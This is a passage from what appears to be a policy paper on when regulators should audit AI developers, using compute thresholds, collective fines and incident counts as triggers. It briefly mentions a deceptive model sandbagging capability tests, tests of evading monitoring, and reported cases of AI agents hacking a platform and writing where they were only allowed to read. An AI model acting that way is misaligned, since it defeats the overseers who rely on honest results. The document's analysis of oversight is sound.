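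Large payments can also leave an industry with the wrong number of firms. A start-up that must pay for the accidents of five large companies may never enter the market. The regulator can compensate by raising the target T, which lowers each firm's payment by a fixed amount without changing the charge for an extra violation. Karp warns that this concession may not be credible if pollution turns out lower than expected, because the public would then be paying the polluters. Charging companies different rates could spare the smaller ones, but Segerson notes that this might count as illegal distortionary taxation.

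Karp's other condition is that an ambient tax changes behaviour only if each company realises that its own conduct affects the total. This is plausible for frontier AI if there are five developers, but it would be unrealistic to expect it of millions of motorists.

### Collective fines and ambient taxes in the laboratory

Alpízar and colleagues tested two ways of fining a group in an experiment with 32 managers of Costa Rican coffee mills, which are polluting businesses. The managers played in pairs, as did 74 students in two separate groups. Each player chose to clean up zero, one, two or three units of pollution, at a total cost of 0, 20, 60 or 120 points respectively. Players received a subsidy for the units they removed, but a pair that removed fewer than four units in total faced a fine of 34 points. In one version, the two players shared the fine. In the other, the experimenters picked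 one player at random to pay the whole fine and lose the subsidy, whether or not that player had done too little.

The economist Anastasios Xepapadeas proposed both schemes in 1991. He wanted the randomly chosen polluter's fine to go to the others so that the budget balanced, but critics showed that this contradicts Holmström's result unless polluters are risk-averse. The experiment therefore did not give the fine to the other players. The two versions then offered identical payoffs on average.

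The best outcome for both players was to remove two units each, which earned 74 points. This was stable, but so was removing one unit each, which earned 47. The table shows the share of pairs that chose two units each, as a range over the five rounds.

| Players | First version played | Second version played |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Shared fine: 13–38% | Random fine: 50–69% |
| First student group | Shared fine: 33–38% | Random fine: 33–57% |
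| Second student group | Random fine: 31–38% | Shared fine: 50–63% |

The order of play mattered more than the type of fine, which suggests that people needed time to learn the rules. Managers missed the target in about a third of their shared-fine rounds, and students who played the shared-fine version first missed it in about half. Every manager who had to pay the random fine cleaned up more afterwards, but only about half of the students who paid it did, and many of those students soon went back to cleaning up less. Some participants told the researchers privately that it was unfair for someone who had cleaned up enough to pay the full fine.

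These results probably overstate how well collective fines would work for AI developers. Each of two players can work out from the total exactly what the other did, but a developer in a group of five could not do this for each of the others. Even with this advantage, many pairs failed to reach an outcome that was both stable and best for them.

In *Exogenous Targeting Instruments as a Solution to Group Moral Hazards*, Spraggon (1998) tested four schemes of the kind Segerson proposed. The schemes could bring a group's total to the target, but individual choices still varied, so some players paid heavy fines even though they had made the right choice. In a later analysis of individual decisions, Spraggon (2002) found that about 67% of subjects behaved as if they were maximising their own earnings. Another 28% seemed to pursue some other goal, and 6% chose at random. The formula's guarantee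 against free-riding applies only to subjects who maximise their own earnings.

Groups did worse when players differed. *Exogenous Targeting Instruments with Heterogeneous Agents* reports six sessions with unequal players, in which groups could reach the target but with substantial inefficiency and inequality. *Ambient-Based Pollution Mechanisms* reports that the distribution of firm sizes also affects group decisions, although earlier theory suggested it would not.

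In Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas (2005), *Efficiency of nonpoint source pollution instruments*, the pollution also harmed the players. A pure ambient tax was very efficient and a group fine fairly efficient, but a tax combined with a subsidy left the group worse off than no regulation. Rio explains that when the subsidy rate is high enough, players stop producing in order to collect the money. An AI regulator that borrowed Segerson's formula should probably leave out the subsidy for low readings.

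### Evidence on triggers that lead to individual action

Experiments on collective payment provide little evidence about a trigger that only starts audits. François Cochard and Laurent Franckx tested such a trigger with 48 students, as Spaeter describes. In each group, two players acted as firms and a third as the agency, and the experimenters reshuffled the groups in each of 20 rounds. Compliance cost a firm 20, a violation caused harm of 50, and the fine was 30. The agency paid 20 per inspection and earned 25 for each violator it caught.

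The theory makes the following predictions for total welfare, where no regulation gives 100 and the best possible result is 160.

| | Agency bound by its announcement | Agency free to change its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Random inspections | 133 | 112 |
| Inspections after a shared reading | 160 | 124 |

When the agency had to keep its word, the reading brought groups close to 160. When it did not, the reading helped much less than predicted, mainly because firms complied far more than the theory predicted even without the reading. Spaeter concludes that a shared reading is a poor substitute for commitment, which contradicts the theory's more hopeful answer.

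The experiment was not designed to find lone violators, but its payoffs allow for them. Catching one violator is worth 25 and inspecting both firms costs 40, so an agency that has to treat the firms alike would ignore a single violation. One firm could then violate permanently while the other complied. Partners changed every round in the experiment, so no pair had time to settle which firm would violate. Five AI companies that meet the same regulator every quarter would have plenty of time to settle this.

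Canada has used regional air-quality readings to trigger rules for individual plants. From 2000 to 2012, the Canada-wide Standards set thresholds for fine particles and ground-level ozone in each region's air. When a region exceeded a threshold, the authorities tightened the operating permits of plants in targeted industries there. Najjar and Cherniwchan (2017), in *Environmental Regulations and the Clean-Up of Manufacturing*, studied plant records from 2004 to 2010. They compared targeted plants with other plants in the same region, in years above and below the threshold, and with plants in regions that never exceeded it. These comparisons help separate the effect of the rules from that of, say, a local recession.

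The stricter rules were associated with a 15% fall in fine-particle emissions from the average affected plant and a 33% fall in nitrogen oxides, which contribute to ozone. Nitrogen oxides are relatively cheap to reduce, and plants did so mostly by switching to cleaner methods. Reducing fine particles usually requires a large fixed investment. In response to the rules on fine particles, the average plant cut its output by 11%, and some plants closed.

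The Canadian rules avoided the unfairness of an ambient tax because each plant answered for its own permit. They also show that officials can act on a shared reading at a large scale. But the study measures how plants responded after their region had crossed the threshold. It does not show whether plants polluted less beforehand to keep the region below it, which is when free-riding would appear. For AI, the fine-particle result suggests that if new duties require expensive testing facilities, smaller developers may cut back or leave the market while larger ones adapt.

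### Auditing one developer at a time

Franckx finds that sequential audits have an advantage when delay does little harm and the law permits unequal treatment. The advantage comes from what the regulator learns from each audit. If the reading shows one violation among five developers, the first audit has only a 20% chance of finding the violator, too low to justify its cost by itself. But if the first developer turns out to have complied, the chance for each of the others rises to 25%, then to 33%, 50% and finally 100% as more developers are cleared. The early audits are worth their cost because they make the later ones more likely to find the violator.

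The table compares this with auditing all five at once. The comparison assumes that the regulator stops once it has found as many violators as the reading showed, and that delay does no harm.

| Violators | Net benefit of auditing all at once | Average audits one at a time | Net benefit one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 15 | 4.5 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 25 | 4.8 | 25.6 |

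The first row is the only one in which the method changes whether the regulator acts, and that change is enough to end the lone violator's immunity.

Delay weakens the result. If each earlier audit reduces the benefit of catching a violator by a fixed amount, searching for one violator among five is worthwhile only if that amount is below 0.5. With two violators, auditing everyone at once is better when the amount exceeds 0.75.

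Better information about suspects shortens the search. Suppose a tip raises the chance that one developer is the violator to 40%, leaving 15% for each of the others. If the regulator audits that developer first, it needs 2.5 audits on average instead of three, and it will keep auditing until it finds the violator as long as each audit reduces the benefit by less than 1. The regulator could also limit the damage from delay by ordering all five developers to preserve their records on the day the indicator crosses the threshold.

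Franckx finds that when delay is very harmful, the agency does better to commit to ignoring some of the information in the reading. The running example shows one way this could happen. Suppose the regulator has only one audit team, and the benefit of a catch falls by 1.5 after each audit. The reading shows two violators, and the first audit finds one. One violator now remains among four developers, so the next audit has an expected benefit of 8.5/4, or about 2.1, but costs 3. The later audits are worth too little to make up the difference, so the regulator stops and does not catch the second violator.

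Developers can foresee that when two of them violate, each has only a 65% chance of paying the fine, so compliance falls from 0.946 to about 0.92 and violations rise from 0.27 to about 0.42 per round. If a rule required the team to audit all five developers once the trigger had fired, regardless of what it found along the way, compliance would return to 0.946. The regulator would waste some audits in the few rounds with two or more violators, but at a harm of 20 per violation, the harm prevented would far exceed the cost of the extra audits.

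## Training compute as a trigger

A regulator that uses a per-developer proxy such as training compute doesn't have to search for the developer responsible. But a compute threshold helps only if the developers above it are the ones most worth auditing and can't easily move below it.

### Counting the operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the Nvidia A100 chip to show how the arithmetic operations in a training run add up. The chip performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. A developer would need about 41,000 of these chips running at full speed to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days.

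A developer can work out its total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, and allowing for idle capacity. It can also start from the model. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use a standard approximation:

compute = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's line and below California's.

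Outsiders often don't know how much compute a developer used to train a model. Epoch AI then estimates it from benchmark scores. For models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 operations, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries, plus 22 models that it could not rule out. Two estimates for the same model can differ by much more than a factor of 2.2. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, while Mertens and colleagues use a figure of about 4 × 10^27. If the audit threshold were 10^26, a regulator would audit OpenAI only if it used the higher estimate.

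The total also depends on which stages of training the rule counts. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a huge dataset. Developers then improve it in post-training, for example through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The EU counts all stages. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because post-training usually added about 1% to the total when they wrote and recounting after every small adjustment would be a burden.

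### How well compute tracks capability

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute thresholds as a first filter, to decide which developers to look at but not which safeguards those developers must adopt. They argue mainly that compute tracks capability, that developers know the amount early, that outsiders can check it, and that a threshold spares small developers.

As training compute rises, a model's loss (its prediction error) tends to fall. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Each of these links is loose, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

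Mertens and colleagues compared training compute with capability for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute explained 80–90% of performance among the best models, but only about a third of the differences across all 809. A threshold near the frontier should therefore pick out the leading models fairly well, but compute is a poor guide to which of the smaller models are most capable.

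Efficiency also varies widely within companies. After adjusting for release date, a developer's models at the 90th percentile of efficiency turned compute into test performance 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. At that ratio, an efficient model trained with 2.4 × 10^24 operations, below even the EU's threshold, could match an inefficient one trained with 10^26.

The frontier result depends partly on the high compute estimate for GPT-4.5, the last model in the comparison. Growth in compute accounts for all of the improvement in the best score on that estimate, but would account for about 60% if the same formula were used with Epoch AI's lower figure. Mertens and colleagues found the same broad pattern when they left out models with estimates of this kind, though this also removed several of the largest models.

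More importantly, the evidence excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) also finds that performance rises with compute, but it omits many of the best models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o1, because it lacks compute estimates for them. Reasoning models now matter most, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four capability measures and attributes the acceleration to them.

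In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, published figures on how much developers can gain after pre-training. The table gives some of these figures, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability score comes from an internal Anthropic index based on Epoch AI's.

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
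| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different capabilities, which Kaplan attributes to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss, but o1 and o3 both score higher. Kaplan was arguing against a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist to cap pre-training loss across the industry. A threshold that counted only pre-training compute would miss the same gains, although compute and loss are different measures. Heim and Koessler's advice to ignore the later stages made sense when those stages were small, but it looks out of date now.

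A threshold of 10^26 operations would miss some frontier models even if it counted every stage of training. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, and that some of them advanced the frontier of AI capability. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress. He added that, because the rules relied on the 10^26 threshold, they did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

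A model can also perform better if its user gives it more computing power to work on a problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing compute thresholds do not account for this. Two companies could get very different results from the same model, though its training compute would be the same for both. Training compute is still a useful first screen, according to the paper.

### Knowing the figure early

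Compute is an early indicator because developers plan their expensive training runs carefully. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the model. Heim and Koessler point out that capability tests can't be used this early, because they need a model to test. The number of users is known even later, after the model is released.

However, the early figure is a weaker guide to the finished model than it used to be. Before a run starts, a developer may know that it will use 5 × 10^25 operations without knowing whether the result will be one of its efficient or inefficient models. Reinforcement learning after pre-training can then raise the model's capability further. A regulator would need updated figures during training, and even then it would not know how much computing power customers will later use.

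### Checking the figure from outside

Companies that rent out chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing its data or the design of its model. Capability tests require more access, and a developer might worry that publishing the results would reveal its technical progress. Heim and Koessler therefore count outside verification as one of the advantages of using compute as a trigger.

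*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the rules in three jurisdictions all rely on training-compute figures that developers report themselves. None of the three has an independent technical way to confirm that the figures are accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. If a developer owns its data centres, no outside chip provider can confirm its figures, so the regulator might have to audit the indicator itself.

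Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then deceive the government about it, given the good chance of being caught. This argument is reasonable for runs far above the threshold but weaker for runs just above it, where a developer may only need to choose a favourable way of counting compute to stay under it.

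### Sparing small developers

A threshold exempts developers that cannot afford large training runs. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the compute for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26. Without a threshold, a regulator would have to examine every new model, and Transformer argues that the testing would ruin many start-ups and rarely find anything dangerous.

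The exemption shrinks as computing gets cheaper. The computing a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.1 years. If that rate holds, a training run that cost $70 million in 2024 will cost $7 million around 2031, and small developers could cross a fixed threshold without spending more.

The level of the compute threshold is now disputed in the United States. Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering it to 10^25 operations for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this would raise smaller developers' costs and give richer laboratories an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks said the leading models were trained with roughly 10^27 operations. Four days later McCandlish said that most of the year's Claude models had used less than a tenth of that. McCandlish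 also thinks the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Adding a revenue test, as California does, would protect small companies at any compute threshold.

### From capability to harm

The harm a model does depends on more than its capability. Heim and Koessler list several other factors: whether the model helps attackers more than defenders, how many people want to misuse it, and how well society can cope with attacks and failures. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which draws on an essay by the company's head of research, Sara Hooker, adds the training data, the safety work that went into the model, and the setting where people use it.

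Cohere compares compute thresholds with those in other fields, such as the birth weight below which doctors treat a baby as at risk. It argues that those thresholds work because evidence ties the measurement directly to the harm. It also warns that regulators may focus on large, harmless models and miss smaller, more capable ones. Cohere develops AI models and so has an interest in how legislators regulate them, but Heim and Koessler agree that compute should not determine which safeguards a model needs.

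Researchers disagree about whether a measure as crude as training compute is still worth using to decide which developers to audit. That depends on how many audits it saves and how many dangerous developers it misses.

### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose five of 40 developers have models that could do serious harm, and the regulator cannot tell which five without an audit. Four of the five exceed a training-compute threshold, as do four harmless developers. Auditing only the developers above the threshold takes eight audits instead of 40 but misses one dangerous developer.

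The table adds the costs from the running example. Each audit costs 3, and auditing a dangerous developer is worth 10 to the regulator. All of these figures are invented.

| | Audits | Dangerous developers audited | Share of audits that find one | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No line, audit everyone | 40 | 5 | 12.5% | −70 |
| Line catches four | 8 | 4 | 50% | 16 |
| Two of the four move below it | 6 | 2 | 33% | 2 |
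| A third moves below it | 5 | 1 | 20% | −5 |

Even a crude filter can be very useful. Auditing only the developers above the threshold is worth more than it costs, even though auditing every developer would cost far more than it was worth.

The benefit disappears quickly when dangerous developers move below the threshold. After two have moved, the regulator misses three of the five dangerous developers and barely recovers the cost of its audits. If a third moves, the chance that an audit finds a dangerous developer falls to 20%. An audit is worth its cost only if that chance is above 30%, so a regulator that decides case by case would stop auditing.

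The regulator might not notice the problem, because the fall from eight audits to six and then to five could look like a sign that the industry is becoming safer. Lowering the threshold would bring the two developers that moved first back under audit, but it would also add harmless ones. In this example, lowering it is worthwhile only if it adds no more than four harmless developers.

### When a developer stays below the line

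A developer will stay below the compute threshold when it would lose less by doing so than it expects to lose by crossing it. The earlier example included only the cost of complying, but the expected loss also comes from the disruption of an audit and from whatever the auditors may require afterwards.

That burden is greatest for the developers the regulator most wants to audit. Suppose every developer above the threshold pays 2 for safety tests, and a developer whose model turns out to be dangerous loses another 6 from delaying its release. A harmless developer will stay below the threshold only if that costs it less than 2. A developer that expects the auditors to find a problem will stay below at any cost under 8. Dangerous developers are therefore likely to be the first to drop below the threshold.

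Mertens and colleagues' results give a rough idea of what a smaller training run costs in performance. In their data, ten times as much compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.) For a model that scores 80%, the formula gives:

| Cut in training compute | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
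| One tenth | 79.4% |
| One half | 76% |
| Nine tenths | 64% |

These figures support the earlier point that developers just above the threshold are the most likely to move below it. For major developers' larger models, the estimated effect of compute is smaller, and the same 90% cut would lower the score only to about 71%.

Heim and Koessler are less worried about this kind of avoidance because a model trained with less compute will generally be less capable and therefore less risky. But this holds only if capability falls along with the compute that the rule counts. If a developer lowers the counted figure with little loss of capability, the regulator misses a capable model. The developer may not even intend to avoid the rule, since better algorithms reduce the compute it needs.

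### A simulation of clustering near a threshold

No one has yet measured whether AI developers bunch below compute thresholds. Xufeng He (2026), in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, studies the general problem with a computer simulation. The data are entirely synthetic, and the author chose the values for costs and harms.

Each simulated market has 80 firms, a regulator and consumers. In each of 240 periods, each firm chooses one of seven strategies, from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. Staying close to the legal limit on risk is cheaper than leaving a wide margin, but it causes more hidden harm. Firms learn by trial and error which strategies pay and copy profitable competitors. The author compared five kinds of regulation, running each 30 times and averaging the results over the last 30% of each run.

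In the table, clustering is the share of firms whose actual conduct is just inside the legal limit. Harm is an index of consumer harm, and the last column measures how much the regulator keeps changing the rules.

| Regulation | Clustering | Harm | Rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague fixed rule | 0.367 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Clear fixed rule | 0.411 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Clear rule with ordinary updates | 0.409 | 0.194 | 0.244 |
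| Clear rule, regulator learns by trial and error | 0.382 | 0.183 | 3.111 |
| Clear rule with updates, randomised margins and an outcome check | 0.380 | 0.177 | 0.200 |

Making the rule clearer increased harm, and it also raised clustering from 0.367 to 0.411 because firms could find the boundary more easily. Ordinary updates reduced harm a little but hardly affected clustering, since firms moved to the new boundary whenever the regulator changed it. The regulator that learned by trial and error did better, but it changed the rules constantly.

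In the last design, the regulator also randomised how close to the limit a firm could come before triggering an audit, and stepped in when it saw signs of harm, even if the firm was formally within the rules. The expected number of audits stayed the same. Compared with the clear fixed rule, harm fell from 0.202 to 0.177 and clustering from 0.411 to 0.380.

Further runs tested the additions separately. Harm went back up to 0.197 without the outcome check, but rose only to 0.179 without the randomised margins. When the regulator had neither but carried out a third more audits, harm was 0.196. In this model, a check on outcomes reduces harm more than extra audits do, but only because the regulator can observe much of the harm.

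The vague rule still led to slightly less harm and less clustering than the best design for a clear rule. This doesn't mean that vague rules are better in practice, because the simulation leaves out courts and legal advice. It also partly builds in the harm from clarity, since clear rules in the model make firms adjust faster and copy each other more. The result also depends on how widely one defines "just inside the limit". With a band almost twice as wide, the last design no longer reduced clustering.

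A compute threshold is a very clear rule, so AI developers could plausibly respond to it as the simulated firms did to their limit. An important difference is that the simulated limit applies to risky conduct itself, whereas a compute threshold only decides who faces an audit. A developer just below the threshold may be very careful or may have skipped every test. An outcome check for AI could mean auditing a developer below the threshold if its model does unexpectedly well on capability tests or causes a serious incident. Randomised margins would give developers below the threshold some chance of being audited.

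### Technology that is harder to inspect

Developers can also respond to audits by changing how easily an auditor can understand their work. Heyes (1994), in *Environmental enforcement when ‘inspectability’ is endogenous*, models a polluting firm that faces this choice. If inspections become more thorough, the firm moves towards more transparent technology. If they become more frequent, it may move the other way, and its environmental performance may get worse. Higher penalties can have the same effect.

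The following example, with invented numbers, shows how this could happen to an AI developer. The developer must run two tests. Skipping the first would save it 3, and skipping the second would save it 1. The fine is 10 for each skipped test an auditor finds. If the developer's systems are easy to inspect, an auditor has an 80% chance of finding a skipped test. Systems that are hard to inspect cost the developer an extra 2 but reduce that chance to 20%.

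| Chance of an audit | Systems | Expected fine per skipped test | Tests skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Easy to inspect | 1.6 | 1 |
| 40%, at first | Easy to inspect | 3.2 | 0 |
| 40%, later | Hard to inspect | 0.8 | 2 |

At an audit rate of 20%, the developer skips the more expensive test and keeps its systems easy to inspect. When the rate doubles, it can't immediately rebuild its systems to make them harder to inspect, so it runs both tests. Once it has rebuilt them, it skips both. Testing therefore rises at first, then falls below its original level. Heyes likewise finds that where technology changes slowly, more frequent inspections have a larger effect in the short run than in the long run.

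More thorough audits would prevent this. If auditors could discover skipped tests 40% of the time even in the less transparent systems, the developer would have no reason to build those systems. It would run both tests and keep its systems easy to inspect.

A compute trigger makes an audit much more likely once training compute crosses the threshold, but it doesn't make the audit more thorough. Heyes's result suggests that a regulator should spend some of the money the trigger saves on improving the audits it carries out, and should wait several years before judging whether the trigger works.

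### Updating the threshold

Any fixed compute threshold will become outdated, but it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. Heim and Koessler give reasons for both. One reason to lower it is that better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute. Reasons to raise it include cheaper chips, which bring more and smaller developers above the threshold, and evidence that models just above it are harmless or that society has learned to handle the risks.

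The two approaches soon diverge widely. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress in algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 18 months. A threshold of 10^26 would have had to fall to about 1.3 × 10^25 to keep matching the same score. Over the same period, the largest training runs grew about eightfold, at Heim and Koessler's rate of four times a year, so a threshold that rose in proportion to them would have reached about 8 × 10^26. A legislature has to decide whether it wants the threshold to mark a level of capability or to limit the number of developers it covers.

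If the threshold stays where it is, the number of models above it will grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of about 10 and 80, and more than 200 by 2030. The projection assumed that developers would keep scaling up their training runs, but McCandlish's figures suggest that at least one leading developer relied less on scale in 2026 than outsiders thought.

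A statute could adjust the threshold automatically, for instance by setting it at one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Officials would not have to update it, but each developer's status would then depend on its rivals. If one company trained a much larger model, the threshold would rise and other developers might drop out of scope, even though their models were no safer than before. Calculating the threshold would also require knowing how much compute the largest run used, which companies usually keep secret.

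Leaving threshold updates to officials risks delay. Heim and Koessler recommend a review at least every couple of months. As of April 2026, the European Commission had not committed to changing the EU's threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, notes that the threshold dates from 2023 and that tens of models were likely to pass it within months.

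Adding a second measure could make the exact compute threshold matter less. Kaplan suggests a mix that includes capability benchmarks after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and resident outside auditors. In the screening example, suppose two dangerous developers have moved below the threshold, leaving three dangerous developers among the 34 there. The regulator could give all 34 a quick capability test at a cost of 0.2 each. If the test flags all three dangerous developers and one in ten of the harmless ones, the regulator carries out about six extra audits. The tests and audits together cost about 25 and bring a benefit of 30.

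The quick test could also be manipulated. Heim and Koessler warn that a company, or a deceptive model, might deliberately do badly on a capability test. If the dangerous developers succeeded in this half the time, the regulator would spend about 21 to gain 15, so the second measure would no longer be worth using.

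## Incident counts as a trigger

An incident, unlike training compute, can be evidence that a developer skipped its safety tests. Most incidents happen inside the systems of developers or their customers, so a regulator can count them only if somebody reports them.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define an incident as an event that caused harm or could have. An event that could have caused harm but didn't is a near miss. An AI agent causes a harmful incident if it deletes a company's files, and a near miss if a permission check stops it first. A reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell an authority about certain incidents within a set time.

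### What developers must report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission accepts as a way to show compliance, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. California's reporting duty is in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

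| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| To whom | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services |
| What | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringements of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches; serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Death or injury from unauthorised access to model weights or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
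| How fast | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | 15 days after discovery |
| Afterwards | Updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution | The developer may amend its report |

If a Californian developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents through the Cal OES portal that developers use. The Californian form covers the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. EU reports also cover the chain of events, the victims, the developer's response and an analysis of the root cause.

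California sets a high threshold for reportable incidents. Harm is catastrophic only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026, the state said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A trigger based on California's official count would have excluded one of the best-known AI incidents of the year. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that California will need to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

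### Telling carelessness from bad luck

Suppose the five developers in the running example together average four incidents a quarter, or 0.8 each, when all of them run their safety tests. (These numbers are invented.) If incidents are independent and come at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of m, the probability of exactly x incidents is

e^(−m) m^x / x!

With m = 4, the probability of eight or more incidents is 5.1%. A regulator that audits all five developers whenever the count reaches eight would therefore have a false alarm about once every five years.

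If one developer's rate doubles, the average rises only to 4.8 and the trigger fires in 11% of quarters, so it would take more than two years on average to fire. If all five developers' rates double, it fires in 55% of quarters.

The regulator could instead keep a separate count for each developer and audit only the one whose count reaches its trigger. The table compares the two designs.

| | Shared trigger at 8 | Separate triggers at 4 | Separate triggers at 3 |
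|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm somewhere, normal rates | 5.1% | 4.5% | 22% |
| Audits per quarter, normal rates | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| One rate doubles: any trigger fires | 11% | 11% | 35% |
| One rate doubles: that developer is audited | 11% | 7.9% | 22% |
| All rates double: any trigger fires | 55% | 34% | 71% |
| All rates double: each developer's chance of an audit | 55% | 7.9% | 22% |

When one developer becomes careless, separate triggers set at four incidents give the regulator about as many alarms as the shared trigger, and each alarm identifies a developer. The regulator also carries out far fewer audits. If it lowers the separate triggers to three, it audits the careless developer twice as often as under the shared trigger, with roughly the same number of audits in normal times.

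The shared count does better when safety declines at all five developers, for example because they all cut testing time in a race to release new models. It then leads to an audit of each developer in 55% of quarters, compared with 22% for separate triggers set at three incidents. A regulator should therefore pool the counts if it is worried about a common decline, but not if it is looking for a single offender.

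The shared trigger at eight also deters too weakly in the running example, where complying costs 2 and the fine is 10. Suppose skipping the tests doubles a developer's incident rate and the regulator has committed to the trigger. A lone violator faces an 11% chance of an audit, so its expected fine is about 1.1, less than the cost of complying. A second violator would raise the chance to 20.3% and face an expected fine of 2.03, which is just enough to deter it. One developer therefore keeps violating, as in the earlier example with an exact count. Lowering the trigger to seven would raise a lone violator's chance of an audit to 20.9% and make all five developers comply. False alarms would then occur in 11% of quarters, and each would lead to five audits.

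### A moving baseline

These triggers only work if the regulator knows the normal rate. After a year at four incidents a quarter, it would have seen about 16, which is consistent with a true average between 2.3 and 6.5 a quarter. A shared trigger at eight would give a false alarm in 1% of quarters if the true average were three, but in 13% if it were five.

The normal rate also rises as more people use AI. If usage grows by half and developers are as careful as before, the average rises to six and false alarms occur in 26% of quarters. If usage doubles, the trigger fires as often as if every developer had become careless. With usage doubled, raising the trigger to 13 would bring false alarms back to about 6%. The count would also be more informative, because the trigger would fire in 81% of quarters if all five developers' rates doubled, up from 55% at the original usage. But the number of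 users may be a poor measure of usage, since one customer can run thousands of agents.

A single flaw can also cause several incidents. If incidents always came in pairs, the average could still be four, but the shared trigger at eight would give false alarms in 14% of quarters. Regulators therefore need a rule for what counts as one incident. In May 2026, thousands of OpenAI agents posted about 18,000 messages on a German wiki that they were only permitted to read, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*. A regulator could count this as one incident or as thousands. The EU's code lets developers report similar incidents together if they meet the deadline for the earliest one.

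A plain count gives a brief data leak and a hospital shutdown equal weight. Giving severe incidents more weight corrects this but makes the total noisier. Suppose that developers average two minor incidents a quarter, worth one point each, and 0.5 severe incidents, worth four points each. The score averages four, but it reaches eight in 13% of quarters even if the developers are just as careful as before, because two severe incidents are enough.

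### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Definitions also determine which harms are counted. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and applied them to ten documented cases. A regulator choosing what should trigger an audit would face many of the same difficulties, although an international response is a bigger step.

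An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the event is within scope. Help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control all trigger escalation immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm. For other events, the assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause and rates the harm on a five-level scale. The remaining criteria concern spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses that reveal a weakness elsewhere.

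Five of the ten cases led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The escalated cases included a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code. One alert concerned an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Researchers obtained 1.5 million access tokens from the database in under three minutes.

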